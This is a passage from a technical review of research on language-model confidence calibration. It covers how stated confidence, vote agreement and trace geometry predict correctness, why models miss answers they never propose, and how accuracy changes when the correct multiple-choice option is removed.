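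This is plausible for some errors, but the paper's experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers put 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B with four amounts of reasoning, and could score only 42% of the responses in the whole study. They report calibration errors of 0.015 to 0.104, while average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.245 to 0.493. Under their own formula, the calibration error can't be smaller than that difference, so at least one set of figures is wrong. If the differences are right, they suggest the opposite of the paper's title, because overconfidence halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning as accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. The rise in accuracy also means that the model often didn't stick to its first answer.

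They propose stopping a trace once the model's stated confidence exceeds the agreement among several continuations by some margin. They haven't tested the rule and acknowledge that it fails when every continuation gives the same wrong answer.

### Commitment and correctness

Stated confidence may reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate prompt, which it had no warning of, it saw its answer again and chose either to give that answer to a user or to reply "I don't know". Kumaran then calculated how well the confidence rating predicted each outcome:

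gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The average gap was 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. It was about as large for the four reasoning models among the eight tested. Kumaran compared this with a score based on the probabilities of the answer options, for which the average gap was close to zero.

A gap of this kind proves little by itself. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore added a stricter test for the four models without reasoning. He removed the part of the stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for and used the remainder as a score. For ratings given as labels, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than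 chance (median 0.49).

This shows that stated confidence contains something that affects the model's behaviour but isn't evidence about the answer, though it doesn't show what that something is. A model that mistakenly believes it is good at a certain kind of question would report high confidence and stand by its answer, which would produce the same results. Kumaran doesn't claim that the ratings aren't confidence. Either way, a developer can't treat the model's willingness to answer as an independent check on its stated confidence.

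The ratings still carry some information about correctness. In every combination of model and question set, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But for models without reasoning, the option probabilities predicted correctness clearly better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two kinds of rating. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a numerical confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, making the number useless. For reasoning models, the advantage of option probabilities disappeared. Stated confidence ranked answers better in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make, probably because a reasoning model has usually reached its answer before it writes the final token.

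Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after it answered. The probes predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66, about the same as the three confidence scores combined. This is some evidence against the idea that hidden states contain much better information about correctness than the model's outputs, although it covers only one model and one set of questions. Most of Kumaran's questions were multiple choice, so the model was usually shown the right answer among the options.

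### How a model can notice an error without the answer

A model can discover that its answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If it proposes 37 as the square root of 1,521, it can multiply 37 by 37, get 1,369 and reject the answer without having thought of 39. In the trace about the Athenian council, the model recalls that Solon set up a council of 400, but the question asks about a council of 500, so it doubts that Solon is the answer. It could have made the same objection even if Cleisthenes had never come up.

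A model also has some reason to lower its confidence when an answer has weak support, such as a name it recalls without any dates, works or places to go with it. If it has also learned that it tends to get a certain kind of question wrong, it can report low confidence before it has a candidate answer.

Each of these checks relies on the model's own knowledge. If a model has learned that a mile is 1.5 kilometres, it will convert 10 miles to 15 kilometres, check this by dividing 15 by 1.5, get 10, and become more confident. The right answer, about 16.1 kilometres, never comes up, and nothing contradicts the wrong one. A wrong answer can also satisfy every condition the model checks, or come with many true but irrelevant details. Self-assessment is therefore least likely to help with well-supported misconceptions, which are also a likely source of errors that the model repeats in every sample.

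Mei and colleagues tested a similar check. They gave a trace to a fresh copy of the model, asked it to look for flaws, and had it state a new confidence in the original answer without asking for another answer. On average over the three models tested, a neutral request to reconsider made calibration slightly worse, while an explicit request to find flaws mostly improved it. The gains came from DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA. Claude became more confident, and the share of its answers rated between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

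It isn't clear that the models found real flaws. On questions that they mostly get wrong, any prompt that lowers confidence in right and wrong answers equally will still improve calibration. The harshest prompt slightly worsened calibration on StrategyQA, an easier set, which fits this explanation. The study doesn't report AUROC before and after prompting, which would have shown whether confidence fell more for wrong answers.

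### Setting an answer against its rivals

Another approach is to show the model some alternatives before it judges. Kadavath and colleagues did this when they listed five of the model's own samples above the proposed answer. In 2025, Victor Wang and Elias Stengel-Eskin proposed a method that has the model generate wrong but plausible alternatives, called distractors, and normalises its confidence against them. In its simplest form, this kind of normalisation divides the confidence in the answer by the total confidence in the answer and its rivals:

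normalised confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ total confidence in all candidates

A question about the Volvo B58 bus, from experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, shows why normalising P(True) across competing answers could help. The model assigned the right answer and a wrong one the same P(True), 0.98, although they can't both be true. Normalising the wrong answer against the right one gives 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.98), or 0.5. If a third company also scored 0.98, the result would be 0.33.

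Normalising a model's confidence across rival answers can work even when none of the rivals is right. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in a wrong answer and, when asked about each separately, 60%, 40% and 20% in three wrong alternatives. The total is 200%, so the normalised confidence in the original answer is 40%. The excess shows that the model accepts almost any answer put to it, which is a good reason to distrust the original 80%.

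Normalisation does not reduce confidence in a firmly held misconception, however. If the model states 95% confidence in the wrong answer and 5% in total for its rivals, the normalised figure is still 95%. Normalisation can also wrongly raise confidence when the total is below 100%. If the model gives 20% to the answer and 10% to each of two rivals, the total is 40% and the answer's normalised confidence is 50%. The missing 60% may have been the model's allowance for an answer that wasn't on the list, which normalisation removes. Normalising only when the total exceeds 100%, or adding "none of these" as a candidate, would avoid this.

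The model that gives the answer also generates the alternatives to it. A model that almost never generates the right answer is unlikely to include it among the alternatives, and those alternatives may be so weak that they make the original answer look better. Asking for distractors can produce more alternatives than resampling does, because the request rules out repeating the first answer, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacked.

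Yoon and colleagues tried a simpler version. They asked four non-reasoning models for four candidate answers, each with a confidence rating, and used the answer with the highest rating. Compared with the standard prompt, this increased calibration error in all eight comparisons on TriviaQA and NonambigQA. AUROC improved in five of them. The largest gain was for GLM-4 on TriviaQA, from 0.675 to 0.737, but the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 76%. The selection may partly explain the increase in calibration error, since taking the highest of four inflated ratings favours the most inflated one. The experiment didn't normalise the ratings, so it isn't evidence against normalisation, but it suggests that asking for alternative answers isn't enough by itself to improve calibration. Mei and colleagues found that a similar prompt with five guesses made little difference to calibration in reasoning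 models.

### Training models to report accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer and ignores the stated confidence. A small change to the reward gives the model a reason to report its confidence accurately. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the average reward is

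q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, p, equals the fraction of answers it gets right, q. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70%, but only 0.43 if it states 95%. When p equals q, the average reward is q², so being right more often also increases the reward.

Training with this reward reduced the calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The initial calibration error of 0.383 may be too low, because the paper also reports an initial overconfidence of 0.523, and the two figures are compatible only if it defines overconfidence in an unusual way. The Brier score, which is more informative, fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 35.8% confidence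 in every answer would have scored 0.230, so the trained model must have learned something about which answers were wrong.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an explicit uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If we ignore a penalty for repetition, the marker raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a properly completed answer also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%, which could account for the whole gain.

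Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The reward has four parts, which count equally:

reward = correctness + format + [1 − (p₁ − s)²] + [1 − (p₂ − c)²]

Here p₁ is the model's confidence before reasoning, and s is the share of its sampled answers to that question that are right. The second estimate, p₂, is its confidence after answering, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first estimate is therefore trained to reflect how hard the question is for the model, and the second to reflect whether its answer is right.

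The researchers trained two models on maths problems with numerical answers and then tested them on other subjects too. The table shows the second estimate before and after this training.

| Test set | 7B, calibration error | 7B, AUROC | 30B, calibration error | 30B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
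| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Training on maths made the models better calibrated on all the other sets, but not always better at telling which of their answers were wrong. On GPQA, the 7B model just became less confident in general. The maths results are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which stage of training to report.

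Rewarding correctness alone increased the calibration error in all eight cases. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce the good calibration Yoon and colleagues found in reasoning models. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets of the two estimates, both models were less well calibrated on the three other subjects, so matching each estimate to its target seems to matter.

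A confidence estimate made before reasoning is relevant to missing hypotheses because it doesn't depend on any candidate answer. A model could learn that it usually fails on questions about obscure record labels, and report low confidence even if it later makes a convincing case for the wrong label. Such an estimate would not help with a question that looks easy but is hard. On the three other subjects, reasoning changed the 7B model's confidence only slightly, raising it by an average of 5.0 percentage points for right answers and lowering it by 3.6 for wrong ones.

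Neither training study separates out the errors in which the model never considered the right answer. That would require splitting the wrong answers by whether the right one appeared anywhere in the trace or in other samples, then comparing the stated confidence in the two groups. The SimpleQA results come closest to such a test, because the models in *CALIBER* got only about 5% of the questions right and probably had no tendency to produce many of the correct answers. After training, the 7B model's average confidence on SimpleQA was probably still around 35%, about seven times its accuracy.

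Training of this kind can teach a model to be less confident in the answers it already gives, but it is also unlikely to supply the missing answers. Guo and colleagues describe a small training update as multiplying the probability of each trace by a factor that grows with its reward. A trace with zero probability therefore stays at zero, and a very rare one can become more likely only if the model produces it during training.

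## Answers never proposed and answers passed over

When a model gets a question wrong, the right answer may never have appeared in what it wrote, or it may have appeared but lost to another candidate. A better way of choosing between candidates could correct the second kind of error but not the first. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence scores computed from a model's text behave the same way for both kinds of error.

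### How often each failure occurs

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how often right answers were passed over or never proposed on 150 competition maths problems. Three open reasoning models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, gave 16 responses to each problem. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared somewhere among the responses 87.7% of the time. So when the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the responses in 43% of cases and missing in the other 57%. The 43% has a wide margin of error (32% to 56%) because there were few wrong votes.

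The split between answers never proposed and answers passed over depends heavily on the task and the number of samples. On Bahuguna's four-option questions, with 64 samples each, the correct answer appeared among the samples but was passed over in nearly all the failures.

Some passed-over answers are visible only in the token probabilities. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models factual questions. For the first token of each greedy answer, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right answer, including its alternative names. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model, the total was at least 20%. This share of wrong answers rose with model size.

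In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" had a combined probability of about 50%, but the model began its answer with "Mos", which had 31%. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning might well have recovered the right answer.

The 47% overstates how common such cases are. In about four-fifths of the cases that Yeom and colleagues counted, the model began with a token that fits the right answer but then continued differently, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was likely to name Adam Smith. Cases like the cathedral, in which the model started with a token that didn't fit, made up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers. The method also needs a list of the right answer's names, so it can explain errors on a benchmark but can't flag them for a user.

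### Measuring how close a trace comes to each answer

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used three multiple-choice sets: the science questions of GPQA Diamond, a sample of 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, and MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions from medical licensing exams. The main models answering the questions were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some tests also used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

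The reasoner receives the question without the options and writes four traces. The researchers cut each trace into overlapping 30-word windows that start every 15 words. An embedding model converts each window and each option into a vector of 3,072 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance between a window and an option is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.

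For each option, the researchers take the distance from the next-to-last window and average it over the four traces. The nearest option becomes the pick. A softmax then turns the distances into probabilities:

P(option j) = exp(βDⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(βDᵢ)

Here Dⱼ is the average distance to option j, and the sum runs over all the options. The researchers fit β on other questions with known answers. The fitted value is negative, about −25 for Gemini on MedQA, so nearer options get higher probabilities. At −25, distances of 0.30, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40 give probabilities of 69%, 15%, 9% and 6%, so the confidence in the pick is 69%.

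On MedQA, this geometric score had an AUROC of 0.82 for Gemini and 0.75 for Claude. On GPQA, it had an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemini and 0.75 for Claude. The GPQA figure for Gemini covers only 117 of the 198 questions, because the researchers dropped any question where they couldn't extract a short answer from all four traces. In a similar test with Llama, the score had an AUROC of 0.76 on MedQA but 0.54 on GPQA, where its pick was right only a third of the time.

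Much of the signal comes from vocabulary. When the researchers replaced the words in the MedQA material with codes that changed from question to question, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.67 for Gemini and from 0.76 to 0.67 for Claude. The remaining signal probably comes mostly from words that the trace and the option share.

They chose the next-to-last window in advance because they thought the last one often just restates the model's answer. On GPQA, the option nearest to the last window was right only 21% to 22% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers take this as a sign that the trace has moved towards the model's own choice. But the model's majority answer on GPQA was right 70% to 78% of the time, so a window that restated it should be nearest to the right option on most questions. Something else about how these traces end, such as stock closing phrases, may be the cause.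 On MedQA and MMLU-Pro, the last window worked about as well as the one before it.

The method also needs a list of candidates from outside the trace. When the researchers measured distances to the model's own short answers instead of the official options, the AUROC on GPQA fell to 0.44 for Gemini and 0.32 for Claude. The official options always include the right answer, even when no trace reaches it, which gives the geometric score an advantage it wouldn't have on an ordinary user's question.

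*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* describes a trace score based on how the model's uncertainty changes over the trace, such as how steeply and evenly it declines. The score doesn't compare the trace with candidate answers. On grade-school maths and logic problems, its AUROC was as high as 0.807, and still 0.801 with only the first few hundred tokens. A signal that appears so early may reflect how hard the problem is for the model more than how good its final answer is. If so, it could still be useful when the model never proposes the right answer.

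### Higher confidence when the right answer is missing

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by drawing five traces for each of about 200 questions per benchmark and sorting the questions into three groups. They counted a question as right if the most common answer was correct, as passed over if at least one trace chose the right answer but another answer got more votes, and as never proposed if no trace chose the right answer. Even in the last group, some traces may have mentioned the right answer and rejected it.

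The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen never-proposed error gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen question from another group. The geometric score is the nearest option's lead over the next nearest, and the vote score is the agreement among the traces. Stated confidence is the rating, from 0 to 100, that the model gave its answer after seeing its own trace.

| Benchmark and reasoner | Against right answers: geometry | Against right answers: votes | Against right answers: stated | Against passed-over errors: geometry | Against passed-over errors: votes | Against passed-over errors: stated |
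|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Gemini | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| GPQA, Claude | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| MedQA, Gemini | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| MedQA, Claude | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro, Claude | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Every embedding and voting score gave never-proposed errors more confidence than passed-over ones. The AUROC for this comparison ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, including two scores not in the table (the entropy of the votes and a probability calculated from the embeddings). A developer who discards the least confident answers would therefore tend to remove the passed-over errors and keep the never-proposed ones. On MedQA, the winning answer's average lead in vote share was 0.97 when it was right, 0.33 when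 the right answer had been passed over, and 0.79 when no trace had proposed the right answer.

Stated confidence mostly did not show this inversion, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.62. A value near 0.5 is desirable here because both groups are wrong and deserve equally low confidence, though it would usually be a bad result. It shows only that confidence was similar for the two groups, not that it was low.

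Much of the vote score's inversion follows from how the researchers sorted the questions. Suppose that on every question, each trace has an 80% chance of giving the same wrong answer and a 20% chance of giving the right one. On about a third of the questions, all five traces will be wrong. These questions count as never proposed and have an agreement of 1. On most of the rest, the right answer will appear once or twice and lose, so those questions count as passed over and have an agreement of 0.8 or 0.6. The AUROC between the two groups would be zero, even though the questions are all equally hard.

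The geometric score partly shares this problem because it averages distances over the traces. If one trace ends near a different option from the others, the average lead shrinks. The sorting affects stated confidence less because stated confidence concerns one trace at a time. This difference may explain the better result for stated confidence just as well as self-knowledge would. Sorting the questions with one set of traces and scoring a new set would have shown how much of the inversion is real.

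The comparison with right answers is more useful for catching missing hypotheses, and it gave different results. The vote score was close to chance, as expected for errors that tend to be unanimous. Geometry did better than stated confidence in five of the six settings, but the margin was clear only for Gemini on MedQA. With AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.88, the geometric score often separated traces that never reach the right answer from correct ones, although Boubnovski Martell and colleagues argue that it cannot distinguish them. One possible reason for the separation is that the right answer was on the list of options. A trace can drift towards an option without ever choosing it, which would reduce the wrong answer's lead.

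These results are based on few errors. The paper gives the rate of never-proposed errors as 35, 19 and 61 for GPQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro. These are probably counts out of about 200 questions, because a rate of 61% wouldn't fit the accuracy it reports on MMLU-Pro. If so, the MedQA figures depend on about 19 never-proposed errors and even fewer passed-over ones. Some of the never-proposed errors may also be due to the test, which compared traces with short arguments that another model wrote for each option. These errors were more common where the arguments resembled each other, so the researchers treat their counts as an upper limit.

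### Why rescaling and more samples don't repair it

Adding a "none of these" option did not correct the inversion. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues varied the option's prior probability, the chance that it applies before the model sees the trace, from 0.1% to 99%. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers stayed the same to four decimal places, because a higher prior lowers confidence in every pick without changing how the questions rank by confidence.

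They also made the softmax sharper, which exaggerates the differences between options and can change how answers rank by score. This raised the AUROC for wrong answers only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68 on MedQA and from 0.53 to 0.56 on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA it stayed at 0.63 to two decimal places. Once the AUROC levelled off, the score depended only on how well the best-matching option fitted the trace. A trace that argues for a plausible but wrong option fits that option well however sharp the softmax is.

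The researchers say that drawing more traces doesn't help either. They don't report a test of this, but there is a good argument for it. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time. Five traces will all miss the right answer 59% of the time, but fifty will almost always include it. The right answer is then passed over instead of never proposed, while agreement on the wrong answer settles at about 90%. If the model practically never gives the right answer, it still won't be proposed.

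Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of samples grows, the vote on a problem converges to the model's most probable answer. The vote's accuracy on a benchmark therefore converges to the share of problems where that answer is correct. Meanwhile, the share of problems with at least one correct sample keeps rising towards the share that the model can ever solve.

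They measured the gap with 256 samples per problem from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on MATH-500. At least one sample was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. So on 43% of problems, the right answer appeared but lost the vote. With Llama 3 8B and 10,000 samples per problem on grade-school maths, at least one sample was right on practically every problem, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%. Some of those right samples may be lucky guesses, which are likely when a model makes thousands of attempts at a problem whose answer is a small whole number.

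Scattered errors help the vote more than these gaps suggest. For the 1B model, the right answer had an outright majority on only 20% of problems. The vote got another 25% of problems right, even though most samples were wrong, because the wrong samples were scattered over different answers.

### A proposer and a judge

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues then replaced the official options with candidates from a second model, called the proposer. Either Gemini or Claude played this role and wrote three lists of possible answers to each question. The reasoner wrote five traces, and a third model, GPT-5-mini, acted as judge and decided whether the lists contained the right answer. The researchers combined the results into three kinds of evidence, which they call channels:

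- Coverage depends on how often the judge finds the right answer in the proposer's lists, how much its verdicts vary, and how many of the lists are readable.
- Geometry measures how close the reasoner's traces come to the proposed answers, and how far the traces agree.
- Verbalization is the reasoner's stated confidence after seeing its own trace again.

The researchers use this setup to divide the never-proposed errors into two kinds. They call an error a coverage failure if the proposer's lists don't contain the right answer, and a commitment failure if a list contains it but none of the reasoner's traces ends with it. The second name is a little misleading, because the reasoner may never have thought of the right answer. If a patient has lupus, for example, the error counts as a commitment failure whenever the proposer lists lupus and all five traces end with Lyme disease.

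The distinction is still useful because the two failures call for different remedies. Showing the reasoner the proposer's list might be enough to fix a commitment failure. Neither model has produced the right answer in a coverage failure, so it would have to come from elsewhere, such as outside documents. Average coverage was about 0.71 on GPQA and 0.83 on MedQA, and it was almost the same whichever model proposed the answers.

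Over the nine pairs of benchmark and reasoner, the median AUROC was 0.73 for coverage, 0.67 for geometry, 0.59 for stated confidence and 0.78 for all three combined. Counting each proposer separately gives 18 settings. Coverage added information beyond the other two channels in all 18, geometry in 16 and stated confidence in six.

### What remains without the answer key

The judge's stored inputs are the reference answer and the proposer's list, and its task is to decide whether a proposed answer means the same as the reference. In one check, the researchers replaced its verdicts with a plain text match against the reference answer, and coverage's AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Researchers can therefore use coverage to diagnose why a model fails on a benchmark, but they can't calculate it in its current form for a question whose answer is unknown.

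Coverage also partly determines the result it is supposed to predict. The researchers count an answer as right if the candidate nearest to the trace is the right one. When the candidates come from the proposer, this can happen only if the proposer listed the right answer, so low coverage guarantees many of the errors. It is therefore unsurprising that coverage contributed independently in all 18 settings.

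Every combination that includes coverage has the same problem. The table gives the medians over the 18 settings, which differ slightly from those over the nine pairs.

| Channels | Median AUROC | Needs the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.72 | Yes |
| Geometry | 0.66 | No |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | No |
| Coverage and geometry | 0.80 | Yes |
| Coverage and stated confidence | 0.74 | Yes |
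| Geometry and stated confidence | 0.69 | No |
| All three | 0.78 | Yes |

The paper's main result is that combining all three channels from four traces beats the vote share from eight, by a median of 0.075 in AUROC and in all six settings with official options. The paper also reports that this takes about half the compute of ten traces. A developer who doesn't know the answers can't get either benefit, because the combination includes coverage.

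Geometry and stated confidence together had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.83, depending on the setting, which is a modest but real signal. Some evidence suggests that geometry adds to voting even without coverage. When the researchers kept the majority answer on every question and changed only its score, the geometric score beat the vote share by a median of 0.06. With a different embedding model, geometry from four traces beat the vote share from eight by a median of only 0.03, and it did worse than the vote share on GPQA with Gemini.

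Geometry's performance also depends on which model proposes the answers. On GPQA, with Gemini reasoning, its AUROC was 0.81 when Gemini also proposed the answers and 0.66 when Claude did. With Claude reasoning, it was 0.80 with Gemini's proposals and 0.68 with Claude's, so Gemini's advantage as proposer doesn't simply come from using the same model in both roles. A developer would need questions with known answers to find out which proposer works best.

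A developer can also use questions with known answers to estimate average coverage. If a proposer lists the right answer on 71% of GPQA questions, the developer can expect it to miss the right answer on about 29% of similar ones. But this estimate is the same for every question, so it can improve calibration without improving the ranking. Ranking the questions would require predicting coverage for each one, perhaps from how much the proposer's lists vary. Those predictions could still be wrong, because three lists can agree and all omit the right answer.

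### Producing new candidates and choosing among them

Ma and Zhang tested several ways of correcting a wrong vote. They collected eight new responses and replaced the vote only if at least five agreed on a different answer. New responses from the same model rarely changed the result. When the vote was wrong, the new responses most often failed to agree on any answer, which means the model did not give many of these wrong answers consistently.

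Having the same model write programs and then running them did better. With a threshold of five, the programs corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 cases and made 0.7 right ones wrong. With a threshold of six, they corrected 2.6 and made none wrong. A program can find an answer by a method the model doesn't use in prose, such as checking every possibility, but Ma and Zhang caution that they didn't establish why the programs helped.

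More accurate models corrected up to 9 votes per 100 cases. However, when one of the two stronger models helped the weakest, using the weakest model's answers as the default always made the combination less accurate than a vote among the helper's eight responses alone. Similarly, with one large verifier, Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe did best when it used nothing from the first model.

Asking a model directly for a wider range of candidate answers can lead it to propose a right answer it would otherwise have missed, but then fail to choose it. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short...* tested this on predictions of a particular person's position on an issue.

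*Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemini Flash was asked for several candidate positions and their probabilities, the right position was among them for 73.2% of targets. The model then chose it in only 34.8% of those cases. A random choice would have been right about 25% of the time, since the model typically offered nearly four different candidates. A method that chose by agreement picked the right position in 81% of the cases where it was available, but it was available for only 33.8% of targets. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall accuracy of about 25% for the varied candidates and 27% for agreement, so making the right position available more than twice as often did not improve accuracy. A model may do better on maths or medical questions, where it can check a candidate against the facts of the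 problem, than on a stranger's opinions.

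## Tests that remove the correct answer from the options

An experimenter can delete the correct answer from a multiple-choice question. A model that detects the omission should reject the remaining options, or at least report less confidence in the one it picks. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, ran this test on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted choosing it as a correct abstention.

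The table shows results for five models. Token-based confidence is the probability of the chosen option's letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four letters sum to one.

| Model | Accuracy, original options | Abstention, right option removed | Stated confidence, original | Stated confidence, removed | Token-based confidence, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | not available |
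| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 28.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 65.7% |

Three of the five models abstained less often than the 25% expected from choosing at random among four options. Stated confidence fell by 12 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 3 to 5 points for the other two OpenAI models, but rose for Llama and Mistral.

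These averages include correct abstentions, which can also be confident, so the share of wrong answers with more than 80% confidence is more informative. For GPT-4o, this share fell from 83% to 69% after the removal. For GPT-5, it was 20% before and 23% after. Confident errors rose from 3% to 19% of all GPT-5's answers, but almost entirely because the model made more errors. Discarding every GPT-5 answer below 80% confidence would have removed most of the errors, but also many right answers, since the model's average confidence was only 81% on the original questions.

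The Llama figures need some caution. Abstentions and wrong answers account for only 95.4% of the questions, and the study reports more confident errors (82.8%) than errors (79.8%). This would make sense if unusable responses also counted as errors. The token-based confidence of 28% is barely above 25%, the lowest value possible for the most likely of four options. The model may have given the options nearly equal probability because the correct one was missing, which would be a useful sign of error. But Tahermazandarani and colleagues report no token-based figures for the original questions, so confidence may have been just as low there.

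The wording of the new option may also have made the better models less likely to choose it. Removing the correct answer doesn't change the description of the patient. If a model works out the correct diagnosis from that description but can't find it on the list, the information was sufficient, so the abstention option isn't strictly true either. This might explain why GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models, abstained less often than GPT-4o.

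In a separate test, the researchers kept the original options and added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. Stated confidence barely changed, which they count as a failure. But accuracy barely changed either, so good calibration did not require lower confidence.

### "None of the above"

Earlier tests mostly used the option "none of the above", which is true when the right answer is missing. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that replacing one of the existing options with that option made their models less accurate and less well calibrated.

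Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option instead, accuracy stayed close to its original level, so the unfamiliar option alone did not cause the drop.

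How often models correctly chose the option depended a good deal on its phrasing. GPT-4o-mini did so 37.6% of the time when the option read "Answer not found" and 49.4% when it stated that none of the options was correct. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate ranged from 13.4% to 32.3% across four phrasings. Another phrase would probably have changed the abstention rates in the clinical study.

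The drop was more than three times as large in business ethics as in maths. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a maths problem calculates an answer first and then looks for it among the options, so a missing answer is obvious. In business ethics, the model has to compare the options, and one will always look best.

They also measured GPT-4o-mini's token-based confidence both with the correct option present and with it replaced, which the clinical study did not do. Replacing the correct option lowered confidence by an average of only 0.03. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so this probability may mostly reflect how definite the conclusion of that reasoning was, as in Bahuguna's experiments.

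Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 medical questions from MedQA. A clinician checked each altered question, and only 68 passed. In the other 32, at least one of the remaining options was presumably acceptable. Tahermazandarani and colleagues don't describe such a check, so some of the answers they count as hallucinated may be defensible.

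On the 68 questions, two reasoning models lost the least accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Four ordinary models lost 26 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-4o falling from 85.3% to 48.5%. The sample is small, but reasoning seems to help. This makes GPT-5's poor result in the clinical study more surprising, unless the wording of the option caused it.

But not all reasoning models do well at this. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* describes a test with bladder images, some of which belonged in a "none of the above" category. OpenAI's o3 recognised 45.5% of those when given no examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, and GPT-4o recognised between 9.5% and 27.3%, depending on the prompt. Both seldom put other images in that category, so they strongly favoured the named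 categories.

### What an abstention option gives away

An option to abstain hints that the right answer might be missing, a hint that someone asking a chatbot about their symptoms doesn't give. Kim and colleagues invited models to say "I don't know" and found that this kind of hint can matter a great deal.

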